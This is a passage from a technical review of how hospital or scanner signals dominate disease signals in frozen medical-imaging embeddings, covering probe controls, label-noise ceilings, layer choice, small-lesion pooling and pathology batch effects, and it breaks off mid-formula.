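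Low resolution is less likely to explain the gap between site and the other attributes. When Rahbar repeated the study with 1.0 mm voxels, which gave 4.6 times as many voxels per scan, the site scores in the two deepest stages were still 0.93 to 0.95. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network also made almost no difference.

### Adjusting for the people at each site

Each ABIDE site recruited its own participants, so a probe might identify the site from differences between the participants. Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the embeddings and refitted the site probe. The score stayed at 0.94 for the network pretrained on brain scans, fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for the one pretrained on CT, and fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained one.

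These figures come from one split, and it is unclear whether Rahbar fitted the correction on the training participants alone. If not, the bias that Snoek and colleagues found would make the remaining signal look smaller than it is. The correction is therefore good evidence that the three recorded attributes explain little of the site signal. It doesn't account for unrecorded differences, such as how much the participants moved during the scan.

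### Looking for a benefit from pretraining

A control is more convincing if it could have shown a benefit from training, so Rahbar looked for any attribute other than site on which pretraining helped. Rahbar compared each of the two pretrained networks with the untrained one for age, sex and diagnosis at five depths, giving 30 comparisons, and counted a lead of at least 0.05 as an advantage.

On a single split, pretraining had an advantage in five of the 30 comparisons. The largest was for diagnosis at the second stage, where the network pretrained on brains scored 0.241 and the untrained network scored 0.084. Over 50 splits, that gap shrank to 0.023, and pretraining kept an advantage only for diagnosis at the second stage with the network pretrained on CT, which scored 0.153 against the untrained network's 0.094. The untrained network led by at least 0.05 in nine comparisons.

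This search can't show that pretraining is useless for clinical prediction. Every network predicted these attributes weakly, so the comparison might have missed a real advantage. Training made a large difference when Liu and He tested object recognition in photographs. They fitted linear probes to identify which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph shows. The probes scored 6.7 percent on a network with random weights, and 68.0 and 76.7 percent on two networks pretrained without labels.

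Both pretrained networks also share one architecture, so the site result doesn't show that pretraining never adds site information. The untrained network already scores 0.956, so a trained network can beat it by at most 0.044, which leaves little room to detect an addition. A harder task, such as one with more sites or with sites that use the same scanner, would leave more room.

### Reading the three scores together

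The table shows how to interpret each combination of scores, assuming the scores are valid and all three probes used the same people and splits.

| Trained network | Untrained network | Raw image | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The hospital is plain in the image, and training is not needed to explain the score. |
| High | High | Low | The architecture makes the hospital easier for a linear probe to read, even without training. |
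| High | Low | High | The hospital is plain in the image. Random weights obscure it, and training preserves or recovers it. |
| High | Low | Low | Training made the hospital readable. |
| Low | High | High | Training removed the hospital signal or made it harder to read. |
| Low | High | Low | The architecture exposes the signal and training hides it again. |
| Low | Low | High | The architecture loses the signal, perhaps by averaging over the image. |
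| Low | Low | Low | The probe found no signal, but there may be one that is too subtle for it or for the number of images. |

Rahbar's structural scans belong in the first row. Cleaner training data would not remove the site signal, because it is present in every scan the networks receive.

A second experiment in the same study shows why the untrained network can't replace the raw image as a control. Rahbar took functional MRI scans of 534 people and calculated how strongly the activity in each pair of brain regions was correlated. A probe on these correlations had a site score of 0.81, which fell to 0.65 after one layer of random weights and 0.36 after five. The correlations also explained 51 percent of the variation in age, but the outputs of the random layers explained almost none. A researcher who ran only the untrained control might conclude that the data contained no information about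 age.

A low raw-image score can also mislead, because shrinking the image destroys fine texture. A probe might fail on a scan shrunk to a 12-voxel cube but succeed on the full scan. Shrinking a chest X-ray to 32 by 32 pixels is convenient because it gives 1,024 values, the same number as a DenseNet-121 embedding. The raw-image and embedding probes then have the same number of weights and the same capacity to memorise.

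Compton and colleagues ran neither control. Their disease networks all started from weights trained on photographs, so the near-perfect hospital scores could be partly due to the photographs, to the disease training, or to neither. Probing a DenseNet-121 with random weights, and another with the photograph weights but no disease training, would distinguish these possibilities. They found that a network trained at one hospital separates images from two others, which suggests that disease training didn't create the signal. They also cite Badgeley and colleagues, who found that embeddings from an untrained network clustered by scanner type. Chest X-rays therefore probably belong in the first row too, though a direct test would be easy to run.

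### How small a patch is enough

To investigate what in an X-ray reveals the hospital, Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital from a square at the centre of each image, enlarged to fill the network's input. One task was to choose among all four hospitals, and the other was to separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest.

| Width of the square in pixels | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
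|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals (chance 25%) | 99.4% | 97.4% | 90.4% | 79.6% | 73.0% |
| Two groups (chance 50%) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

If the squares came from images already shrunk to 224 pixels, the smallest covers 1/784 of the picture, too little to contain a metal marker in a corner or the outline of a heart. These networks were trained to identify hospitals, so their accuracy measures the hospital information in the pixels rather than how much of it a network trained to detect disease keeps.

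Together, the two rows show that a patch of 64 pixels almost completely reveals the group, but reveals much less about which hospital in the group took the image. A network that recognised the group perfectly but guessed within it would be right half the time among four hospitals. The actual accuracy was 73.0 percent, which implies that the network chose the correct hospital about 73 percent of the time when it had the correct group.

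The two groups also differ in file format, a difference that Dack and Dai removed by converting the files. NIH and PadChest use PNG, which stores pixels exactly, while the other group uses JPG, which discards fine detail. File format may therefore contribute to the two-group result, although shrinking an image blurs most traces of compression, and the groups could also differ in how people processed the brightness. File format can't be the only clue, because Dack and Dai's network still identified the collection almost perfectly after the conversion.

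### Lungs, outlines and scrambled pixels

Dack and Dai took the opposite approach and removed one kind of information at a time from the whole image. They also trained their networks on the task from scratch or end to end, without a frozen embedding. The scores are for a ResNet-50 and account for both missed and wrong identifications. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| What remained of the X-ray | Score |
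|---|---|
| Lung region, top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Only the pixels of the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 99.0% |
| Lung region, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8% |
| Lung region, shrunk to 64 pixels a side | 97.4% |
| Lung region, shrunk to 32 pixels a side | 93.7% |
| Organ outlines | 88.6% |
| Filled organ shapes | 86.6% |
| Lung region, every pixel shuffled | 62.5% |
| Lung and heart pixels, every pixel shuffled | 57.8% |

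Keeping only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels removes the text, markers and background, but the hospital can still be identified almost as accurately. Cropping an image to the organs that matter for diagnosis therefore doesn't stop a network from identifying the hospital.

Shuffling patches breaks up the anatomy but keeps the texture inside each patch, and the score remains near 98 percent. Shuffling every pixel also destroys the texture, leaving only the number of pixels at each brightness level, and the score is still halfway between chance and perfect. Dack and Dai had already adjusted each image to the same average brightness and spread, so this result must come from subtler features of the distribution, such as a surplus of very dark pixels.

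Dack and Dai conclude that brightness and texture drive the result and that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. Their scores fit the claim about brightness and texture well, but the claim about anatomy is too strong, since outlines alone gave 88.6 percent. The X-rays contain several clues to the hospital, and a network that loses one can use another. If removing a clue lowers the score only slightly, the network can do without that clue, but the clue alone may still be enough to identify the hospital.

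The outlines may reflect framing and resizing as well as anatomy. The lungs fill 33 percent of the average PadChest image and 26 percent of the average CheXpert image, possibly because PadChest images are framed more closely. Dack and Dai also resized every image to a square. This would squash an X-ray that was taller than it was wide, so the shape of the organs would partly depend on the original image's proportions.

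A vision transformer scored 61.3 percent on the same outlines, 27 points below the ResNet. The ResNet's result proves that the information is there, so the transformer's low score reflects its difficulty with such images. Testing only the transformer would have made the outlines seem less informative than they are.

### Whether resizing leaves the mark

Shrinking an image can itself add a clue to which hospital it came from. Some resizing functions calculate each new pixel from only the four nearest old ones, and averaging four pixels with independent noise halves the noise. Wang and colleagues reduced the NIH images to 1,024 pixels a side, and a researcher may then reduce them again to 224. If both steps average four pixels, the NIH images would keep a quarter of their original noise, while images reduced straight from full size to 224 pixels would keep half. The NIH images would then be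 smoother than the others, even at the same size.

Two studies of internet photographs disagree about how much such effects matter. Liu and He trained a network that identified the source of a photograph 84.7 percent of the time, but they suspected that it might be using traces of compression or colour processing. To test this, they degraded both the training and the test images and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 80.2 percent with strong colour distortion, 78.1 percent with heavy blurring and 75.1 percent with heavy noise. It fell to 78.4 percent when the images were reduced to 64 pixels a side, and to 68.4 percent at 32 pixels. All these scores were far above chance, and Liu and He concluded that low-level traces were not the main reason the network could identify the source.

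Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) object in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that these forms of damage leave traces of the original image size. The three collections of photographs differ in typical size, and an image enlarged from 100 pixels looks smoother than one shrunk from 640. They tested this explanation in three ways on the same collections.

First, they generated textures with no content and gave them to networks trained on the real photographs. Three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the 1,000 textures made at 100 pixels to DataComp, a collection where that size is common. They assigned between 493 and 571 of the 1,000 made at 640 pixels to the collection where that size is most common. Both results are above the 333 or so expected from guessing.

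Next, they shrank every photograph to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, which partly evens out the traces of earlier resizing. Accuracy fell from about 85 percent to about 70 percent. Some of that drop may come from lost detail, because a 112-pixel image has a quarter as many pixels as a 224-pixel one. The remaining accuracy was still far above chance, and much of it may come from other clues.

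Finally, they shrank each photograph to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted one version from the other. Networks trained only on these differences reached 88 to 89 percent, higher than on the photographs themselves. The difference is almost blank for a small photograph, because shrinking removed almost nothing, and full of fine edges for a large one, so it clearly shows the original size. It also contains the outlines of objects, so the experiment doesn't completely separate size from content.

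Together these experiments show that Liu and He ruled out too much. Resizing probably explains much, but not all, of the accuracy on photographs. Saleknia and Sabokrou also showed that frozen embeddings retain traces of resizing. They enlarged photographs with software that sharpens detail, then fitted a linear probe to DINOv2, a network pretrained on photographs without labels. The probe distinguished the originals from the enlarged copies 76.6 percent of the time, although each pair showed the same scene.

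They recommend grouping the embeddings without using the labels, which gave 50 percent on that task, the same as chance. This is a reasonable way to test whether two collections show different things, but it can miss a hospital shortcut, because grouping follows the largest differences between images and a network can exploit a small one.

Neither study used X-rays, and Saleknia and Sabokrou limit their conclusion to photographs from the web. There are good reasons to expect a similar effect in X-rays. Dack and Dai report that image sizes differed across the four collections, and the PadChest copies they used were the smallest. Images within one X-ray collection can also be more uniform in size than web photographs, as the NIH images are, which would make any trace of resizing more consistent.

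Resizing probably doesn't explain all of the hospital signal in X-rays, however. Shuffling every pixel destroys the smoothness that resizing creates, and the score was still 62.5 percent. A researcher could measure how much resizing contributes with the split-half test that detects mismatched loading scripts, by shrinking half of one hospital's images directly to 224 pixels and the other half to 1,024 pixels and then to 224.

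### When one simple measurement explains the score

Researchers can take the raw-image control further by replacing the image with a few simple measurements, and an example from cancer research shows why this is useful. In radiomics, software calculates hundreds of predefined measurements from a tumour's image, such as its texture or brightness, and researchers combine a few of them to predict survival. *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019) examined one such combination of four measurements and found that three were closely correlated with the tumour's volume. Volume alone predicted survival with a c-index of 0.64, which means it put 64% of patient pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper concluded that the combination was a substitute for volume and that brightness and texture didn't matter.

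*A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) describes a way to check whether a supposed texture measurement actually measures texture. The test randomly rearranges the voxels' brightness values, which destroys texture but leaves volume unchanged, so a measurement that stays the same can't be measuring texture. The study marked measurements for exclusion if they failed this test and also correlated above 0.8 with a measure of shape.

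A simple baseline for a hospital probe is to fit the same classifier to each image's original height and width, average brightness and share of black pixels. If the classifier can identify the hospital 95 percent of the time from those four numbers, 99 percent accuracy from an embedding needs no elaborate explanation.

The same idea can be used to check disease probes. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) recommends training a cancer classifier on only the empty background of a slide, where it should perform poorly. It also recommends removing the regions essential for the diagnosis. If the classifier still performs well, it must be using something other than the disease, and the hospital signal is an obvious candidate.

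### Scanning the same people at several sites

None of these controls fully separates the effects of the equipment from those of the patients, because both affect every image. The most direct solution is to scan the same people at every site. Any consistent difference between sites must then come from the equipment or how staff used it.

Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites, in 411 sessions. For each scan they calculated the correlation in activity between every pair of 268 brain regions, which gives 35,778 values. They analysed these together with scans of patients and healthy volunteers whom the sites had recruited separately, using the model

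correlation = average + equipment effect + recruitment effect + disorder effect + personal effect + noise

The travelling men have no recruitment effect, since the same nine went everywhere. Suppose that for one pair of regions, healthy volunteers average 0.30 at site A and 0.24 at site B, while the travelling men average 0.29 and 0.25. The equipment then accounts for 0.04 of the 0.06 difference between the volunteers, and the remaining 0.02 comes from whom each site recruited. The full model estimates all the effects at once. These are the typical sizes it gave, measured as standard deviations over the 35,778 values:

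| Source of variation | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 0.066 |
| Equipment and scanning protocol | 0.041 |
| Psychiatric disorder (three disorders) | 0.030 to 0.038 |
| Recruitment (healthy people and two patient groups) | 0.021 to 0.027 |

The equipment effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the recruitment effect, and larger on average than the effect of any of the three disorders. The main contributor to the equipment effect was the direction in which the scanner encodes position, which changes how the image distorts. The manufacturer came next, followed by receiver coil type and scanner model.

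The recruitment effect was still substantial. Yamashita and colleagues tested whether it came only from chance differences between small samples, which should shrink as a site recruits more people. A model in which each site draws on a different population fitted better, although they could compare only six sites. If that model is right, a hospital probe could identify a site partly from its patients, no matter how many the site scans.

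These sizes can't be converted into probe scores, because a probe combines thousands of small differences. Either the equipment or the recruitment might be enough for near-perfect accuracy. A researcher could also settle this with travelling subjects, by fitting the site probe on each site's ordinary patients and scoring it on the travellers. If the probe predicted the right site for every scan of the same person, the equipment and protocol would be sufficient on their own. ABIDE has no such scans, so Rahbar could adjust only for recorded attributes.

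The design also allows a more selective correction. *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* used travelling subjects to subtract the equipment effect while keeping differences between the sites' participants, which may matter medically. Ordinary adjustment for site removes both. Yamashita and colleagues estimate that their correction reduced the equipment effect by only 29 percent, and nine healthy men aged 24 to 32 are a narrow basis for correcting scans of older patients.

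Chest X-rays are harder to study this way because every image exposes the volunteer to radiation. Hospitals could instead compare X-rays from patients who needed them on two machines within a few days, though a patient's illness may change between the two. Another option is a phantom, an object built to imitate part of the body, like the model pelvis in *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images*. A phantom is identical at every site and can be scanned any number of times. But it has no disease and only approximate anatomy, so a network trained on patient images may process images of a phantom differently.

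## What a low disease score shows, and how to test the probe's sensitivity

If a hospital probe scores 99 percent and a disease probe on the same embeddings scores 75 percent, the network may encode the hospital better than the disease. But the disease score could also be low because of label errors, too few images, or a poor choice of probe or layer. Most of these problems lower the disease score much more than the hospital score, so a researcher has to check for them before comparing the two.

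### Label errors put a ceiling on the score

Hospital labels contain almost no errors, but the software that extracts disease labels from reports makes many. Let π be the share of images labelled positive that really show the disease, and π′ the share of images labelled negative that really show it. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give a result that can be written as

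measured score = 0.5 + (π − π′) × (true score − 0.5)

for both balanced accuracy and the AUC. Suppose that 70 percent of the positive labels are right and that 5 percent of the images labelled negative have the disease. A perfect detector would agree with 70 percent of the positive labels and 95 percent of the negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of 82.5 percent. A probe with a true accuracy of 90 percent would appear to score 76 percent. The second figure assumes that the errors are unrelated to how the disease looks in the image.

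Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 images per label from each collection. The table shows the share of labels each radiologist confirmed, and the highest score a probe could reach, given that share, by detecting the disease itself. These maximum scores assume that no image labelled negative has the disease, so the true maximums are probably lower.

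| Label | Confirmed, MIMIC-CXR | Ceiling | Confirmed, CheXpert | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 80% and 95% | 90% and 97.5% | 50% and 65% | 75% and 82.5% |
| Effusion | 55% and 70% | 77.5% and 85% | 70% and 65% | 85% and 82.5% |
| Pneumonia | 45% and 40% | 72.5% and 70% | 35% and 15% | 67.5% and 57.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% and 40% | 65% and 70% | 20% and 40% | 60% and 70% |

Several of these ceilings fall within or below the 70 to 80 percent that Compton and colleagues' disease probes scored, so label errors alone could account for much of the gap between the disease and hospital scores. But the ceilings are rough, because with only 20 images per label, sampling error can move a ceiling by about 11 points either way, and the two radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images.

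A probe can also exceed the ceiling by learning the software's mistakes. For example, reports on patients with chest drains often mention pneumothorax even after it has resolved. If the software records those mentions as positive, a probe can match those labels by detecting the drain.

Better software would remove many of the errors. In 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the report supported the radiologist's view. But the reports don't always match the images. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-ray studies and found no abnormality in 194 whose reports had been labelled abnormal.

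The most direct check is to have radiologists relabel some test images from both classes, then score the same probe again. Relabelling 200 images from each class would estimate the ceiling to within about 4 points. Errors in the training labels can also make the probe itself worse. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the boundary with the lowest balanced error on noisy labels also has the lowest balanced error on clean labels, but logistic regression and support vector machines minimise other quantities, so this isn't guaranteed for them.

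Some error will remain even with careful labels, because an X-ray doesn't always show enough to determine the diagnosis. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) shows how to use labels from several people per image to estimate the best score any classifier could reach. One part of the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of the number of labellers, so halving that part requires four times as many labellers.

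### Few images with the disease

A probe may also score poorly because it has too few training examples to find a good boundary. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) shows this with the text of radiology reports. Linear probes on a frozen network had an average F1 score of 0.481 with 100 labelled reports, 0.792 with 1,000 and 0.861 with the full training set. The embeddings were the same each time, so a researcher with only 100 reports would have badly underestimated what they contained.

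To check whether the disease probe had too few training images, one can fit it on increasing numbers of images and plot the test score. If the curve is still rising, the final score is only a lower bound on what the probe could reach with more images. It also helps to cut the hospital probe's training set to the same size as the disease probe's. If the hospital probe still scores 99 percent with 50 images, the hospital is easier to learn from few images than the disease, but a probe trained on more images might still detect the disease.

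### Information that a flat boundary misses

Suppose one number in an embedding measures the brightness of the lungs. Fluid makes the lungs look whiter, and air around them makes part of the image darker. If the number is +1 for half of the sick patients, −1 for the other half and 0 for everyone healthy, the best single threshold detects only one of the sick groups and has a balanced accuracy of 75 percent. The square of the number would identify every sick patient. A label such as "Any", which combines several diseases, could easily produce this pattern.

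The usual check for nonlinear patterns that a linear probe would miss is to fit a small neural network to the same embeddings and splits. Rahbar used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, but reports figures for this comparison only for site, where the linear score was already near 0.95. The check matters more for age, sex and diagnosis, which scored much lower, but it would also be less conclusive for them. On an embedding of 768 numbers, this network has about 49,000 weights for a two-class task and only about 382 people to learn from. If it does no better than the linear probe, the reason may be overfitting.

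Larger collections give a fairer test of how much a linear probe misses. *From Embeddings to Accuracy* (Li, Merkow and colleagues, 2025) used 8,842 radiographs in seven categories, including fractures, pneumothorax and several kinds of tube. On embeddings from MedImageInsight, a network trained on many types of medical image, logistic regression, which draws a linear boundary, did almost as well as a small neural network, with mean AUCs of 93.5 and 93.7 percent. On weaker embeddings from a DenseNet-121 trained on photographs, the choice of classifier mattered more, and the mean AUC ranged from 76.5 to 81.8 percent across five classifiers.

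Disease information that is encoded nonlinearly probably doesn't explain most of the gap that Compton and colleagues found. Their networks learned to predict disease from a weighted sum of the embedding, so training pushed disease information into a form that a linear probe can read. This explanation is more plausible for networks that were never trained on disease labels.

### The last layer may be the wrong one

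Clinical information is sometimes easier to find in an earlier layer than in the last one, which researchers usually probe. The table gives Rahbar's highest score for age, sex or autism diagnosis at each of the five stages.

| Network | Collection | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | ABIDE-I | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
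| Pretrained on CT | ABIDE-I | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Untrained | ABIDE-I | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Pretrained on brain MRI | ABIDE-II | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pretrained on CT | ABIDE-II | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Untrained | ABIDE-II | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Scores for age changed the most with depth. On ABIDE-I, the probes explained 36 to 43 percent of the variation in age at the third stage but only 2 to 13 percent at the fifth. Someone who probed only the last stage would conclude that these networks hold little information about age. The untrained network's scores rise and fall similarly, so the peak in the middle doesn't come from pretraining. Choosing a better layer doesn't reverse the comparison with site, because site still scored about 0.9 at the third stage.

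Part of the drop may come from how Rahbar fitted the probes. The embeddings get longer with depth, but the age regression used the same light penalty on large weights at every stage. The last two stages have 384 and 768 features, and the training set has only about 382 people, so a lightly penalised regression can fit the training ages almost exactly and then predict badly for new people. Tuning the penalty separately at each stage, or reducing every stage to the same number of features, would show how much of the drop comes from the fitting.

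In other networks, the choice of layer matters to varying degrees. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested four frozen networks on several sets of medical images. Adding up classifier scores from 12 layers beat a linear probe on the last layer by 1.8 to 29.9 points. The best single layer was at most 6.1 points behind the combination, so one well-chosen layer would have captured most of the largest gain. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) also found, in more than 144,000 probe evaluations, that the final layer's output was often not the best choice. But *MedProb* (2026) reports that accuracy barely changed over the last ten layers of networks that answer questions about medical images. For one network on pathology questions, accuracy stayed between 80.4 and 82.8 percent.

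Sweeping over layers takes little compute, because a single pass through the network produces the embeddings from every layer. The researcher should use validation images to choose the layer, and run the same sweep for the hospital probe.

### Small findings disappear in the average

A DenseNet-121 embedding averages each feature map over a 7-by-7 grid, which weakens the signal from small lesions more than the hospital signal. Suppose a lesion raises one cell of one map by two standard deviations. A threshold on that cell would correctly show whether the lesion is present 84 percent of the time. Averaging over the 49 cells divides the lesion's effect by 49 but, if the cells vary independently, divides the background variation by only 7, so a threshold on the average would be right 56 percent of the time.

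Averaging shrinks the background variation but not a hospital difference that affects every cell. Even if the hospital difference raised each cell by only half a standard deviation, a quarter of the lesion's effect, a threshold on the average would identify the hospital correctly 96 percent of the time. Neighbouring cells in a real image tend to vary together, which would reduce the hospital's advantage, and a probe can combine many maps. But the example shows how a network could respond more strongly to a lesion than to the hospital and still produce embeddings from which the hospital is much easier to predict than the lesion.

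One can check this by probing the embeddings of individual patches before the network combines them. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) used whole-image embeddings to classify chest X-rays and patch embeddings to outline findings in them. For pneumothorax, smaller patches gave better outlines. When the location of a finding is unknown, a probe can score every patch and keep the highest score, though scoring more patches raises the chance of a false alarm.

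### Positive controls with a known signal

A positive control tests how weak a signal the probe can detect, which none of these checks shows. It involves adding a known signal to some of the images and running the same probe to find it. If the probe misses a signal of a given size, a low score for findings of about that size can't show that the images lack them.

Muthyala, Yin and colleagues ran this kind of control in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (June 2026). They used 492,724 frontal X-rays from NIH, MIMIC-CXR and Emory University, and made small changes to half of the images in each test. The changes included dots, lines, blurred squares, a faint grid resembling scarred lung tissue and a hazy bright spot, and covered between 0.0003 and 0.39 percent of the image. For comparison, a lung nodule 4 mm wide covers about 0.01 percent.

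They tested five frozen vision transformers, which compute an embedding for each patch of the image. RAD-DINO was trained on chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP on medical images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on everyday images. For each model, they compared the standard whole-image embedding, the average of all patch embeddings, and the average of only the embeddings for patches that touched the change. The probe was a class-weighted logistic regression. They chose its penalty by cross-validation within the training set and scored the probe once on held-out images.

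These are the AUCs on the NIH images, with the range over the five networks:

| Change | Share of image | Whole-image embedding | All patches averaged | Only patches at the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 4 pixels wide | 0.0015% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 |
| Fine grid, 32 pixels wide | 0.098% | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Directional blur, 64 pixels wide | 0.39% | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 |

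The whole-image embeddings carried disease information, with AUCs of 0.642 to 0.913 for an enlarged heart, edema and lung lesions across the three collections. Adding the small changes to the test images lowered those AUCs by no more than about 0.001 on average. A good score on a disease that affects a large area therefore does not show that the same embedding can reveal a small one.

### Where the signal is lost

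Muthyala and colleagues conclude that the patches retain the signal and that the network loses it when it combines them. The fine grid supports the first part of this argument. A linear classifier on the pixels around the grid had an AUC of 0.999 or higher, so the signal was clearly in the images, but the whole-image embeddings missed nearly all of it.

The result for the 4-pixel blur is harder to accept. A ResNet-50 trained on a small window around the blur reached an AUC of only 0.685, yet the frozen patches appeared to detect it almost perfectly. When the team added 4-pixel changes at each network's own input size, neither the patches nor the whole-image embedding detected them. The paper explains which patches were averaged for altered images, but not for clean ones. If the clean averages used different positions or more patches, a probe could tell the groups apart without detecting the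 blur. Using the same positions in both groups would rule this out. The patches still had an advantage in the test at each network's own input size, but it was less dramatic. Changes 16 and 32 pixels wide gave AUCs of 0.692 to 0.994 for the local patches and 0.505 to 0.895 for the whole image.

To test whether the loss was specific to transformers, the team ran the same probe on a frozen ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It was trained on photographs with DINO, a label-free method in the same family as those used for DINOv2 and DINOv3. The probe's AUC was 0.500 for both the 4-pixel and 8-pixel blurs, on both NIH and Emory images. For the 64-pixel blur on Emory images, it was 0.600, close to DINOv2's 0.619. The weakness is therefore not limited to transformers, but the comparison doesn't show where the signal is lost. The ResNet-50 received images shrunk from 1,024 to 224 pixels, which makes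 a 4-pixel blur less than one pixel wide, so the signal may have been lost before the network processed the image.

### Real lesions and what synthetic ones leave open

Muthyala and colleagues also tested real lesions in 3,543 NIH images on which radiologists had drawn boxes. Probes on the whole-image embeddings predicted whether each image contained a given type of lesion. The team then split the positive test images at the median lesion size for each type.

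| Lesion | Typical share of image | AUC, smaller half | AUC, larger half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 0.07% | 0.574–0.689 | 0.686–0.831 |
| Nodule | 0.19% | 0.605–0.661 | 0.689–0.854 |
| Mass | 2.1% | 0.627–0.783 | 0.665–0.936 |

The larger lesions were easier to detect in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and lesion type. The biggest gap was for nodules with RAD-DINO, where the AUC was 0.611 for the smaller half and 0.854 for the larger. The figures for masses are uncertain because there were only 31 test cases.

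In a second test, the probe had to distinguish lesion boxes from random regions of the same size in images without that type of lesion. Patches inside the boxes gave AUCs of 0.899 to 0.991, compared with 0.562 to 0.862 for the whole-image embeddings. Some of this advantage may come from anatomy, because lung lesions occur in particular places while random regions can fall on the shoulder or the background. Only the patch probe could use that difference. Taking the comparison regions from the same positions in other patients would make the test fairer. The test also relied on a radiologist's box to select the patches, so it measures what the patches contain rather than how well a system could find lesions unaided.

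Performance on the synthetic changes did not reliably predict which network would do best on real lesions. On the 64-pixel blur in NIH images, DINOv3's whole-image embedding had an AUC of 0.726, compared with 0.537 for RAD-DINO's. In the test with lesion boxes, RAD-DINO's whole-image embedding did better on nodules (0.836 against 0.756) and masses (0.862 against 0.702). RAD-DINO had trained on chest X-rays, so it may have learned to represent nodules without becoming sensitive to an artificial blur. A blurred square also lacks a lesion's shape and its effects on the surrounding tissue.

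A more informative positive control would insert realistic nodules of several sizes and contrasts, in positions where nodules occur, and record the faintest ones the probe can detect. The clean images should go through the same editing software without having a nodule added, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting traces of the editing.

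## Measuring which signal dominates: hospital and tissue type in pathology models

A hospital probe that scores close to 100 percent on every network can't show which network has the weakest hospital signal, or whether that signal is stronger than the one for tissue or disease. Measures that compare these signals are most developed in pathology, where researchers mostly study foundation models. These are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled tissue images and then reused for many tasks, usually with their weights frozen.

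### Three classifiers on the same embeddings

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine of these models on two public collections. They took slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) for 210 patients with the same type of lung cancer at five sites. The other collection, CAMELYON16, has lymph node slides from women with breast cancer at two Dutch hospitals. The researchers drew about 50,000 tiles per site and used 60 percent of the patients for training, 10 percent for validation and 30 percent for testing.

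Using one cancer type held the diagnosis fixed, but patients still differed between sites. Eleven of the 38 patients from one site had stage IIIB cancer, compared with three of the 172 from the other four.

They fitted a linear probe and two other classifiers to each model's embeddings. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training embeddings from each site and assigns a new tile to the site with the closest average. The nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the tile to the most common site among its five closest training tiles.

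The linear probe was almost perfect on CAMELYON16, where chance accuracy is 50 percent, and exceeded 90 percent for most models on the five TCGA sites, where chance is 20 percent. The two distance-based classifiers exceeded 90 percent on CAMELYON16 and 75 percent on TCGA for most models. They also found less site information in Virchow than in three other recent models, UNI, Phikon and Prov-GigaPath. The linear probes could barely show this difference because their scores were already near perfect. The five-site test set had a huge number of tiles but only about 63 patients, so small differences between models mean little.

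### Why stain normalisation affects distances more

Laboratories stain tissue with dyes before scanning it, and the colours differ slightly between laboratories. Stain normalisation adjusts each tile's colours to match a reference. When Kömen and colleagues applied two common versions, all three classifiers became less accurate. The distance-based classifiers lost more accuracy than the linear probe, which still scored over 97 percent on CAMELYON16 and over 80 percent on TCGA for most models. Kömen and colleagues infer that normalisation removes the strongest part of the site signal and leaves subtler features that a linear probe can still use.

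The difference comes from how each classifier weights the embedding's numbers. Suppose one number reflects colour, with averages at two hospitals that are 8 units apart and a standard deviation of 2 within each hospital. Another reflects fine texture, with averages 0.4 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the nearest-centroid classifier is right 98 percent of the time and the best linear probe 99.8 percent.

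Now suppose normalisation shrinks the colour difference from 8 units to 1 and leaves the texture unchanged. The nearest-centroid classifier falls to 61 percent, because random variation in colour swamps the small texture difference in its distance calculations. The linear probe still scores 98 percent, because it can give the texture number a large weight.

Kömen and colleagues found further evidence that the site signal strongly affects distances by reducing the embeddings to the few directions of greatest variation. With ten directions, the nearest-neighbour classifier did almost as well on UNI and Phikon as it had with the full embeddings. Virchow and another model, CTransPath, needed 20 to 30.

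### The robustness index

Kömen and colleagues also found that a tumour tile could be as far from tumour tiles at the other hospital as from normal tiles at its own. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this kind of comparison into a single score, the robustness index:

Rₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ)

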